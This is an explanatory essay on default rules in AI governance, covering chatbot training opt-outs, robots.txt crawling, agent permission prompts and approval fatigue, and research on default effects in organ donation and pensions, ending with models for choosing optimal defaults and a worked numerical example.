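# Default rules in AI governance, from crawler access to agent permissions

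## What a default rule is and what it decides in AI

A default rule is the setting or legal outcome that applies when the person entitled to choose does nothing. Such rules long predate AI. In *Deciding by Default* (2013), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds them in phones, rental car agreements, savings plans, health insurance and website privacy. In AI, default rules determine whether a company may copy a website and whether a person's chats help train the next model. They also determine when the model behind a product changes, what software may do on someone's behalf without asking, and what a company records about its users.

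ChatGPT has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may use the person's conversations to train its models. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, but OpenAI does not train on content from business, education and healthcare workspaces by default. If two people type the same question, one in a personal account and the other in a business workspace, and neither changes the settings, OpenAI may train on the first person's question but not the second's.

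OpenAI had to choose a default because a conversation either goes into the training data or stays out. Even when a company says it leaves the decision to its users, it still decides what happens to the conversations of those who make no choice, and many experiments have found that people tend to keep the default.

### Opt-in, opt-out and forced choice

Under an opt-in, a use or feature is off until the person turns it on, while under an opt-out it is on until the person turns it off. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes a change from opt-in to opt-out that Anthropic announced in August 2025 for its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if the user had explicitly enabled this, but after the change it could train on them unless the user disabled it.

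The third arrangement is a forced choice, in which no option is preselected and the person must pick one before proceeding. Economists call this an active choice or active decision. Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, gives the example of a social network that requires first-time users to choose their privacy settings before they can enter.

Forced choices are rarer than they seem, because someone still has to decide what happens to people who don't answer. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a large American financial company that, until late 1997, required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. About 5% never returned it, and the company treated them as having said no, a rule it had not publicised. *Active Choice, Implicit Defaults,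 and the Incentive to Choose* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2021) calls this an implicit default and considers it useful. When people who made no choice lost an insurance subsidy, those with the least to gain from it were more likely to let it go.

Online sign-up screens often present a default as a choice by filling in the answer in advance. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the 2025 change as giving users the choice to allow training. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that new users saw this choice during sign-up with training already enabled. Both descriptions are accurate, but the design is an opt-out because a person who clicks through without changing the setting ends up in the training data.

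In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a pre-ticked consent box. Planet49, a German company, ran online lotteries whose entry page had a ticked box consenting to advertising cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. The court's *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019) explains that a box the user must untick does not produce valid consent. Pressing the button to enter the lottery doesn't produce it either, because consent has to be specific. The case was about cookies and does not by itself settle what AI training requires, but it suggests a quick way to classify any sign-up screen by asking what happens to a person who presses "continue" without reading anything.

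Any of these kinds of choice can also be bundled, so that a person can refuse one thing only by giving up something else they want. ChatGPT users once had to give up their chat history to refuse training in the settings. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* described the 2024 change that let them refuse training there and keep their history. Before that, a user who wanted both had to file a request on a separate privacy portal. Smaller bundles remain. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives users access for more sensitive work, even when the training switch is off, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. A user who has opted out but presses thumbs down on an answer gives OpenAI permission to train on the entire conversation.

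### Five decisions that defaults settle

The first is crawling, in which programs called crawlers fetch web pages automatically. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to gather training material and to find pages that help answer users' questions. A website can object through robots.txt, a file stating which crawlers may fetch which pages. Martijn Koster devised the system in 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, later made it a formal internet standard. The paper describes the rules as requests, "not a form of access authorization", and says that a site that wants real protection needs something like a password.

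The standard also lets a crawler fetch a page by default if the site has no robots.txt file or the file contains no rule that applies. If a server failure makes the file unreachable, the crawler must assume that crawling is disallowed. Most sites do not address AI crawlers by name. In a September 2026 sample of 668,523 sites, about 13% had explicit rules for them, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Some of the others presumably have general rules that cover every crawler, so the share with any rule that applies to AI crawlers is probably higher.

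The ChatGPT switch controls data use. In training, a model learns from large amounts of text, images and other material. Chats are one source of this material, and companies can also use searches and photos. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes the model as learning patterns and connections, rather than storing text as a database does.

Agent permissions are a newer use of default rules. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or buying something. A permission prompt is the agent's request for its user's approval before it takes an action. The default determines which actions trigger a prompt and which go ahead without one.

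When a developer replaces the model behind a product, users who do nothing usually get the new one. Some customers can stay for a while on a pinned version, a dated model that does not change until they switch to another.

Monitoring, the last of the five, covers what a company records about its users and how it uses those records. Users can turn off only some of this. A temporary chat in ChatGPT stays out of the user's history and isn't used for training, but OpenAI may keep it for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Turning off ChatGPT's memory, which personalises its answers, leaves certain safety features running.

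| Decision | Who sets the default | Who lives with it | Who gains when nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crawling | Authors of the standard, companies that run crawlers, firms that host or protect websites | Site owners, and people whose work is on their sites | AI developers, wherever silence counts as a yes |
| Data use | The company behind the chatbot or app | Users, and the people they write about | The company, under an opt-out |
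| Agent permissions | The agent's developer, sometimes an employer | The user, and whoever receives the agent's emails or shares its files | With few prompts, the developer, and also the user until something goes wrong |
| Model updates | The developer | People who have built habits or software around the old model | The developer, which can retire the old model, and users whom the new one suits better |
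| Monitoring | The developer or an employer, within the law | Users, and the people they mention | The company, and possibly people whom a misuser would have harmed |

In most rows, the party that sets the default also gains when people leave it alone. Sunstein's *Deciding by Default* warns that whoever picks the default may be self-interested or just badly informed. That is a reason to examine these defaults closely, but it doesn't prove they are bad, since users can gain from inaction too. Someone who never thinks about model updates, for example, may well be happy to get a better model for free.

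### Meaningful human control

It is harder to tell whether people have any real say under a default than whether a switch exists. The debate on autonomous weapons offers useful vocabulary for this question. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on harm from weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its 2013 memo for diplomats in Geneva, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, pointed out that putting a person somewhere in the process guarantees very little, because that person might press a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information.

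The same memo describes a less obvious form of control. Some existing weapons search an area for anything with the heat signature of a combat vehicle and strike the first match. The commander does not pick the target, but does choose the area and limit the time. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can know what else is at risk and call the attack off. A person can therefore have real control by setting limits in advance, provided the limits are tight enough to foresee what will happen inside them. Article 36 (2016) later named timely human judgement, the potential for timely intervention and accountability among the key elements of human control.

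None of this defined "meaningful", and governments still have not agreed on rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and gave experts two more years to draft a text. Philosophers have got further. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper turns this into two necessary conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control.

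They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, so that if the reasons or the facts had been different, it would have behaved differently. One of their illustrations is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow. It did well on its pictures but would have called any husky in the snow a wolf. An untouched default has a similar weakness. If one person would gladly share their chats and another would hate to, but both leave the setting alone, the company treats them identically. The outcome may suit one of them, but it does not depend on what either wants.

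The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. It grows out of Fischer and Ravizza's demand that the decision be the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's list of cases that fail this demand includes "strong nudging", along with brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. They don't say when nudging becomes strong, but a default that people can easily leave presumably doesn't count.

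They meant the idea to apply beyond weapons, and mention the abuse of personal data as one possible case. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes its use in many other contexts, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to agents that send drafts and schedule meetings. The latter also cautions that an agent can follow a person's immediate intentions perfectly and still fail the more distant reasons behind them. For example, someone might approve twenty emails to a client one at a time and later find that the number of emails annoyed the client.

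The account needs one adjustment to apply to default rules. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the human whose reasons count can be a designer or a legislator as well as a user. A training default that carried out its designers' plans could therefore satisfy their account even if no user had heard of it. That makes sense if the worry is finding someone responsible for a death. For a default rule, the person who needs control is the one entitled to choose, and four questions test whether that person has it.

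1. Does the person know the choice exists?
2. Can they change the setting without losing something else?
3. Do decisions arrive at a rate they can attend to?
4. Can the effect be undone?

To know about a setting, a person should have some idea that it exists and what it does. Having once scrolled past a notice is not enough. The second question covers bundled choices and settings that take an hour to find, because lost time is also a loss.

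A user who gets forty permission prompts in an hour can refuse every one, but may well stop reading them after the tenth. This decline in attention is known as approval fatigue. Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* argues that people have limited bandwidth, and that opt-in designs and mandatory choices use some of it up. If that is right, asking people more often can leave them with less control.

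Turning a setting off does not always reverse what happened while it was on. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user turns training off, Anthropic stops using that user's new chats and drops the stored ones from future training runs. However, the data stays in models already trained and in training already underway. A user who discovers the opt-out a year late is therefore less protected than one who uses it on the first day.

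All four questions concern the person who can change the setting, but many of the people affected cannot. Only the owner of a website can edit its robots.txt file, so a writer who posts a story on someone else's platform has no say in what the file allows. An agent's user may approve an email that discloses a colleague's illness. When a man pastes his sister's messages into a chatbot to ask how he should reply, his settings determine where her words go.

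## Experiments on how strongly defaults steer people

Researchers measure how strongly a default steers people by giving two groups the same decision and changing only what happens to those who do nothing. People in one group must opt in to get the option, while people in the other get it unless they opt out. If 30% of the opt-in group and 55% of the opt-out group end up with the option, the default has changed the outcome for 25 of every 100 people.

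In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues pooled the comparisons of opt-out and opt-in defaults that they could find up to May 2017. They had 58 results from 73,675 people, in studies of 51 to 41,952 participants. On average, people were more likely to end up with an option when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in, with a standardised difference of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). This statistic, Cohen's d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. It lets researchers combine studies that measured different things, such as dollars invested and boxes ticked.

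Percentages are easier to picture. In the 38 results that concerned a yes-or-no choice, the average gap between opt-out and opt-in was 27 percentage points. Jachimowicz and colleagues converted such percentages into d with an arcsine transformation, whose standard form is

d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

where p₁ is the share who end up with the option under an opt-out and p₂ the share under an opt-in. The formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the same d means fewer percentage points there. At d = 0.68, an option that a third of people take under an opt-in would reach two thirds under an opt-out, while one that starts at 10% would reach about 38%.

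That is a large effect for the field. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite meta-analyses that put the effect of healthy-eating interventions, such as smaller plates, at 0.23, and that of letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' at 0.32. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), a later meta-analysis, found a similar effect for defaults, 0.62. The two meta-analyses of defaults probably draw on many of the same experiments, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

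Results vary widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were indistinguishable from zero, and two showed the default pushing people away from the default option. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Almost two thirds comes from differences between studies in the same article, so a single team can get quite different effects from different defaults.

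Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain only a little of this variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and somewhat smaller ones on environmental choices. In *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they suggest that people care less about most purchases, whereas views on the environment are strong and divided. Nothing else they checked made a detectable difference, including whether people saw the default online or on paper, whether the study was done in a laboratory or in real life, and whether money was at stake. With 58 results, they could easily have missed a modest difference, but they found no sign that defaults are weaker online.

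### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz and colleagues took their explanation from earlier work by Isaac Dinner and others, which describes three psychological channels. A default may work through one or more of them.

The most obvious reason people keep a default is that doing so takes no effort, while changing it means reading the alternatives, choosing one and perhaps filling in a form. Someone who doesn't want to think about the question can stop as soon as the default seems good enough.

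People may also take a default as advice. A new employee who finds herself enrolled in a pension plan may infer that the company recommends it. David Tannenbaum and colleagues found that defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

The last channel is endowment, the sense that one already has the option. Once people regard something as theirs, they judge the alternatives by what they would have to give up, and losses usually weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. A label alone can produce some of this effect. In an experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, people found a policy more attractive when researchers arbitrarily called it the status quo.

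To find out which channels matter most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders, neither of them an author, read every study and rate how strongly its design would trigger each channel. Each extra point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, added about 0.32 to the effect size, d. The presence of endowment added 0.31, although this result fell just short of significance in a stricter analysis. Effort made no measurable difference.

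The effort needed to change a default may still matter. The experiments in the meta-analysis rarely varied it, so the analysis could not detect its influence. Outside the laboratory, it varies a great deal. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Software companies can make similar changes by moving a switch from the sign-up screen to the fourth page of a settings menu, and the published experiments offer little help in predicting the effect.

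### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any options. Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether nudges work at all, because of publication bias. If researchers publish their successes but not their failures, the average effect in published studies will be too high.

The argument began with a meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues of more than 200 studies and about 450 effects, covering over two million people. They estimated the average effect of a nudge at d = 0.43 (0.45 in an early version of the text). They also found that small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as you would expect if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They judged this bias to be moderate and stood by their conclusion, but conceded that the true average was probably lower.

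Two groups reanalysed the same data and disagreed with the original estimate. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) fitted many models of how results might go missing and gave most weight to those that predicted the data best, which lowered the average effect to 0.04. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

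Neither letter shows that defaults fail. Maier and colleagues give no separate figure for defaults, only one for a broader category, "structure", which also covers changes in the range of options, the effort an option takes and its consequences. The estimated effect for that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. Szaszi and colleagues explicitly exempt defaults from their warning, but they base this on the 2019 meta-analysis, not a new test.

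The trim-and-fill method looks for a lopsided pattern in published effects and adds the studies that seem to be missing. When Szaszi and colleagues applied it to nudges in general, the average effect fell to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues applied it to defaults, it added eight studies with large effects and raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They suspect that researchers don't bother to write up further replications of a well-known effect. They also warn that such tests are less reliable when results vary as much as theirs do, so the 0.80 is not a better estimate than the 0.68. Still, the research on defaults doesn't show the usual sign of inflated results.

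The debate has since shifted to whether an average across all nudges is meaningful. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the effects in the data are positive. The corrections reach an average near zero by assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which requires many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. Those studies may exist, but the data fit equally well with the possibility that most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot. Even in the model that Maier and colleagues used, the effects in the expected direction average 0.26.

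The largest effect in the data, a d of 3.08, illustrates the problem with averages. It comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who cleared their plate got the same score, so scores varied very little, and dividing by that small variation inflated d. Replication Index calculates that total calories, a better measure from the same study, would give about 0.80. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, had already argued in 2022 that both the original average and the corrected one were meaningless. A companion post, *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), challenged another much-quoted comparison, in which nudges moved behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in academic papers and only 1.4 in trials by government teams. That comparison has little to do with defaults, because the government trials mostly tested reminders and simpler letters.

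Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, is more pessimistic. He describes a review of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, whose corrected average effect was indistinguishable from zero. The review rated most of the meta-analyses as poor and found no reliable way to predict which nudges would succeed. The evidence for defaults is stronger than for most nudges because many separate experiments show a large effect. Still, the figure of 0.68 is best read as a summary of the experiments that researchers chose to run and publish, and it would poorly predict the effect of any particular new default.

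### Organ donation

All of these figures measure what people choose, or what a form records them as choosing. What happens afterwards can differ from that choice, and organ donation is the best-studied example.

In 2003 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some were told that residents were not organ donors unless they signed up, and 42% of them agreed to donate. Others were told that residents were donors unless they objected, and 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so physical effort can hardly explain the gap. The third group's result was close to the opt-out group's, which suggests that many people counted as non-donors under the opt-in rule would have said yes to a direct question. However, the choice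 was imaginary, and each group had only about 50 people.

Johnson and Goldstein then compared consent rates for organ donation across European countries, and their chart of the results became common in lectures on the subject. The average rate was about 15% in the four opt-in countries and 98% in the seven opt-out countries. The Netherlands, then an opt-in country of 15.8 million people, had sent more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, without changing the rate.

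The 98% counts everyone in an opt-out country who has not objected, including people who have never heard of the rule. The difference in actual donors was much smaller than the 83-percentage-point gap in recorded consent. After adjusting for education, religion and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under an opt-out and 14.1 under an opt-in.

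Even that estimate could be misleading, because opt-out countries may differ from opt-in countries in ways that no adjustment captures. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed countries over time instead. They found five places that had switched from opt-in to opt-out and had reliable records from before and after: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of donation were already rising there by about 2.7% a year. They found no further increase from the switch. The best estimate was a 1.7% fall in the odds, with a range from a 3.5% rise to a 6.6% fall. They also found that donations did not grow faster in the years after the switch, as they might have if the new rule needed time to work.

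Five countries is a small sample, and the study left out 34 other opt-out countries, mostly for lack of old data. But the result has a plausible explanation. In many countries, including Chile, Sweden and Wales, doctors still need the family's consent. Where doctors follow the family's wishes, the default decides the outcome only if neither the dead person nor the relatives have expressed a view, which is rare. Dallacker and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to opt-out in such places would increase the organs recovered by 0% to 5%.

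The opt-out may even make the family's decision harder. In experiments, people saw a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one, and relatives who are unsure are more likely to refuse. So Ralph Hertwig, one of the paper's authors, suggests in the Max Planck Society's *Organ donation* that people could be required to record a yes or a no when they apply for a driving licence or an identity card. Donation rates also depend on other parts of the system. Spain adopted an opt-out in 1979, but its donation rate began to climb only ten years later, after it had built a network of transplant coordinators. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Tannenbaum, likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

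Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, asked whether switching to an opt-out default for organ donation might discourage living donors, such as people who give a kidney to a friend. They compared six countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept an opt-in default. After the switch, deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million, or 7%, which could easily be chance. Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%, a statistically significant drop.

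Some researchers think people assume that a new opt-out law has solved the organ shortage. To test this, they surveyed 435 people in Germany, which has an opt-in system for organ donation, and Austria, which has an opt-out system. The Austrians were less willing than the Germans to give an organ to a friend or a stranger while alive, but equally willing to give one to a close relative.

According to the University of Basel's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?*, the economist Stefan Felder disputes the fall in living donors. He objects to the choice of comparison countries because the method assumes that living donation would have followed the same trend in both groups without the change in law, and rates in Turkey and Cyprus fluctuate too much for that. He also rejects the assumption that people react before a new law formally takes effect, because it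 puts pandemic years into the "after" period. When he drops that assumption, the fall in living donors disappears and the rise in deceased donors becomes significant.

Felder's point about the pandemic is serious, because England, the Netherlands and Scotland all switched to opt-out between May 2020 and March 2021, when hospitals were postponing transplants. Slovakia, Argentina and Wales switched well before the pandemic. Güntürkün and colleagues estimate a drop in living donors in those three countries too, but none of the three estimates is distinguishable from zero. The crowding-out effect is therefore unproven. For deceased donors, the estimates range from no change to a modest rise, far smaller than the sixfold difference in recorded consent.

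### Pensions

Defaults take effect more directly in retirement saving than in organ donation. If a company enrols its staff automatically, the payroll system deducts the contributions, and no relative has to agree.

The classic study, by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), found that 86% of employees participated in the savings plan under automatic enrolment, compared with 37% to 49% of those who had to sign up themselves. Later papers often reduce this to a single figure. Jachimowicz and colleagues write that employees were 50% more likely to join, and Keller (2011) writes that enrolment was 50% higher. The widest gap was close to 50 percentage points, but the relative increase was larger than 50%.

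After people join a plan, their retirement savings still depend on how much they contribute, whether they stay in the plan and whether they withdraw the money when they change jobs. A default can add members who save little or leave early, which a count of first-day enrolments would miss. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, James Choi and colleagues found that the long-run effects of automatic saving policies were smaller than the early figures had suggested.

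In organ donation, someone else can override the default at the end, while in pensions, people's own later decisions weaken its effect. Both cases show why any claim about a default should be checked for whether its figure measures the setting or the eventual result.

### Search engines

Search engines are a familiar digital example. More than 75% of searchers used Google, the default in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, according to a Behavioral Scientist article by the researchers behind the 2019 meta-analysis. They attribute this partly to how few people care deeply about which search engine they use.

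Google's market share is weak evidence on its own that defaults steer people, since many would pick Google anyway. Its payments to be the default search engine are stronger evidence. Google paid Mozilla and Apple, which make Firefox and Safari, billions of dollars in a single year, and it would have had little reason to spend so much if it expected users to switch to Google by themselves. But the payments show only what Google thought the default position was worth, and it may have been paying partly to keep rivals out. To measure how many people the default moves, researchers would have to change it for a random group of users and leave it the same for the rest.

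### From rare decisions to AI settings

The switch that controls whether a chatbot company can train on a user's conversations closely resembles the decisions in these experiments. It belongs to a consumer product, people see it once or twice, and many have no firm view about it. These features suggest a strong default effect. Distrust could weaken the effect, because people who suspect an AI company's motives are less likely to take its default as advice.

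The gap between the recorded choice and the outcome should also be smaller than in organ donation, because software can apply the setting without a family's agreement. It is harder to tell from the records what people want. If 95% of a chatbot's users leave training on, that may be no better evidence of their wishes than the 98% of Europeans who had "consented" to donate their organs. Some of the chatbot's users would have said yes if asked, and others don't know the setting exists.

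Crawling is more like organ donation, because in both cases someone else acts after the choice is recorded. Refusals in robots.txt are only requests, so a default that added them to millions of websites could greatly increase the number of recorded refusals but reduce copying much less.

In most of the experiments, people who do nothing keep what they have, so inertia and the sense of ownership both favor the default. When a developer replaces an AI model, users who do nothing lose the one they were used to. The effort of switching back, if that is possible at all, still favors the new default, but any attachment to the old model now works against it. An average across studies of organ donation forms and savings plans is little help in predicting the net effect.

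Agent permissions differ most from the decisions studied in this research. Most of the experiments concern a single decision that people rarely make, such as whether to join a pension plan or become a donor, but a person supervising an AI agent may face hundreds of permission prompts in a day. Each prompt is a small forced choice, and Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded forced choices from their analysis, which compared only opt-ins with opt-outs.

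Many explanations of default effects assume that people accept defaults to save time or effort, but *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) found little research on how the time available to decide changes these effects. This gap matters for agent permissions because someone in the middle of a task may spend two seconds on a permission prompt, while a new employee can think about a pension for days.

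With repetition, people might get better at spotting dangerous requests, or approval fatigue might set in. In *Emotion Beyond Bias*, Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) argue that when behaviour needs continual self-regulation, changes to people's surroundings tend to stop working once they are withdrawn. An employee enrolled in a pension by default goes on saving without thinking about it, but a permission prompt protects users only while they keep paying attention. Evidence on prompts therefore has to come from people who approve one action after another, as in a study of 1,053 testers approving agent commands.

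## How to choose between opt-in, opt-out and a forced choice

The traditional rule for setting a default is to give people what most of them would choose, which lawyers call a majoritarian default. This saves effort because fewer people have to change anything. If 70% of customers want a warranty, for example, a contract that includes one by default leaves only the other 30% with something to change. In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar rule, which is to pick the default that the fewest people leave. A company can apply this rule by counting who changes the setting, without asking anyone what they want. However, the count misses people who dislike the default but never get around to changing it.

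Another option is to make everyone choose. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, weighs the effort of making decisions against the harm from making them badly. A forced choice works well when people want different things, understand the question and would rather answer it themselves, especially if whoever would set the default is badly informed or untrustworthy. A default is better when the question is confusing and people mostly want the same thing. Sunstein also considers personalised defaults, which are based on each person's past choices. These could suit people with different preferences without asking them to choose, but they require information about each person, which is awkward for a privacy setting.

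All of these rules aim to give people what they want. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that the law should sometimes set a default that the better-informed party dislikes, so that it has to reveal what it knows to escape the rule. This is called a penalty default. The standard example is a nineteenth-century English case about a mill that stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft for repair. The court held that the carrier did not owe the mill's lost profits, because the owners had not made clear what a delay would cost them. Under that rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has to say so, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

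Keeping AI training off until the user agrees works partly by making the company raise the subject. The company knows far more than its users about what it does with their chats, and under an opt-out it has little reason to tell them. But what it says when it asks for agreement may be one-sided. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) observe in *Rethinking Nudge* that a bank that needs its customers' agreement has a strong incentive to explain the benefits of a service, while customers still struggle to find out about the possible harms.

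### What it really costs to leave a default

The choice between minimising opt-outs and forcing a choice depends on why people keep defaults that don't suit them. Goldin and Reck (2017), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, start from a simple model in which a person leaves the default d for their favourite option x* only if

u(x*) − u(d) > γ

Here u measures how good an option is for a person, and γ is the cost of leaving the default, inferred from that person's behaviour. Suppose an employee would gain $1,500 by changing his savings rate but doesn't. Whatever his reason, he is acting as if the change would cost him at least $1,500. Goldin and Reck call this an "as-if" cost.

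If he finds pension paperwork truly miserable, the cost is real, and forcing him to choose would hurt him. If he simply forgot, he would lose almost nothing by choosing. Goldin and Reck write π for the share of the as-if cost that is real, so a person who leaves the default ends up with

u(x*) − πγ

When π is 0, a forced choice is ideal, because all employees get their favourite option and choosing doesn't make them worse off. When π is 1, a forced choice is worse than any default, because everyone who would have stayed with the default had a good reason to. Data on people's choices can't settle which value is right, because the employee who forgot and the one who hates paperwork both do nothing. In the published version of the paper, Goldin and Reck (2022) conclude that across a broad class of models, nobody can identify the best policy without taking a view on π.

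They applied the model to retirement contributions at three American firms. A forced choice was the best policy if the real costs were less than 6%, 9% and 8% of the as-if costs at the respective firms, or roughly $120 to $180 for a typical employee. Above those thresholds, it was better to minimise opt-outs, which at all three firms meant a default contribution of 6% of pay, the rate that earned employees the most matching money.

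The thresholds are low percentages of very large as-if costs. At the firm with the 8% threshold, as-if costs averaged $2,028 for an employee on the median salary of $40,000, so the threshold was $162, or more than eight hours of the employee's time at about $19 an hour. Filling in the form usually takes less than an hour, although comparing the options takes longer. Goldin and Reck therefore think a forced choice was probably best for these employees.

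They also consider a forced choice the riskier policy. They measured each policy's losses against an ideal in which everyone gets their favourite option at no cost. With the default that minimised opt-outs, employees at the same firm lost between 0.4% and 0.5% of their earnings, whatever the value of π. With a forced choice, the loss ranged from nothing to 4.4%. If every value of π from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected loss is 2.3% with a forced choice and 0.4% with the default. If π is certain to be below 0.1, the forced choice does better, with a loss of 0.24% compared with 0.40% for the default.

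In a later version of the paper, Goldin and Reck (2020) add that people may also choose badly when they do choose. Someone who saves too little because retirement feels far away may make the same mistake on a compulsory form, and a high default would have protected them from it. So the case for a forced choice holds only if people put off decisions but make them fairly well once they have to.

The 6% to 9% range comes from a decision worth thousands of dollars that an employee might make once, so it does not carry over to a chatbot's settings. If a user's as-if cost of changing a privacy setting were $20, 8% of it would be $1.60, and the time the user spends on even a minute or two of reading might be worth more than that.

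### Whose opt-outs should count for more

Goldin and Reck could prove that minimising opt-outs is best only under restrictive conditions. For example, people's ideal options had to be spread symmetrically around a single peak. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, found a more general rule by working out what the best default looks like as the cost of leaving shrinks towards zero. Their answer is still to minimise opt-outs, but with some people counting for more than others. When the options form a continuous range, as savings rates do, each person's weight is

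w = η (1 − 1/(3β))

where η is the person's cost of leaving relative to the average. The other term, β, describes how accurately they see that cost. A β of 1 means they see it correctly, and a β of ½ means they act as if it were twice as large.

The 3 in the formula comes from the average loss among people who stay with the default. Some have exactly what they want and lose nothing. Others are almost bothered enough to leave, so the default is nearly as bad for them as the burden of leaving. Small losses grow with the square of the distance between the default and a person's ideal, so the average loss among those who stay is a third of the maximum. Sparing someone the burden of leaving therefore brings a net benefit of about two thirds of that burden. But if people exaggerate the burden threefold, those who stay lose as much on average as they save, and the weight falls to zero. If they exaggerate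 it even more, the weight becomes negative, and the best default is one that drives as many people as possible to choose for themselves.

When there are only a few options, such as being an organ donor or not, the weight is η, which is never negative. Minimising opt-outs is therefore the right approach even if people greatly exaggerate how hard it is to opt out. This is because when opting out is easy and the options differ greatly, almost everyone who stays with the default has the option they want.

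A plain count of opt-outs works as well as a weighted one if people's biases and the difficulty they have opting out are unrelated to their preferences. That may not hold for privacy settings. If the people who most want privacy also find settings menus hardest to use, their opt-outs should count for more than other people's.

Most AI settings have two positions, so this result seems to favour whichever default fewer people would change, provided that people leave a default they dislike when leaving is easy. In Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's simulations, the result also held up reasonably well as an approximation when leaving was harder, but someone who never opens the settings page behaves as if leaving were impossible.

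### A worked example

In this invented example, an app can share its users' data or keep it private. Of its users, 60% prefer sharing and 40% prefer privacy. Only 20% of each group check the setting. They change it if it's wrong for them, and lose 1 in doing so. The others leave it alone. A user who prefers privacy but ends up sharing loses 20, while one who prefers sharing but ends up with privacy loses 5.

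If sharing is on by default, it is wrong for the 40% who want privacy. A fifth of them pay 1 to turn it off and the rest lose 20:

0.4 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20) = 6.48

If sharing is off by default, it is wrong for the 60% who want to share. A fifth of them pay 1 to turn it on and the rest lose 5:

0.6 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5) = 2.52

Suppose a forced choice costs every user 2 in time and attention, and that everyone answers correctly.

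| Rule | Users with the wrong setting | Average loss per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing on by default | 32% | 6.48 |
| Sharing off by default | 48% | 2.52 |
| Forced choice, asked once | None | 2.00 |
| Forced choice, asked twice | None | 4.00 |

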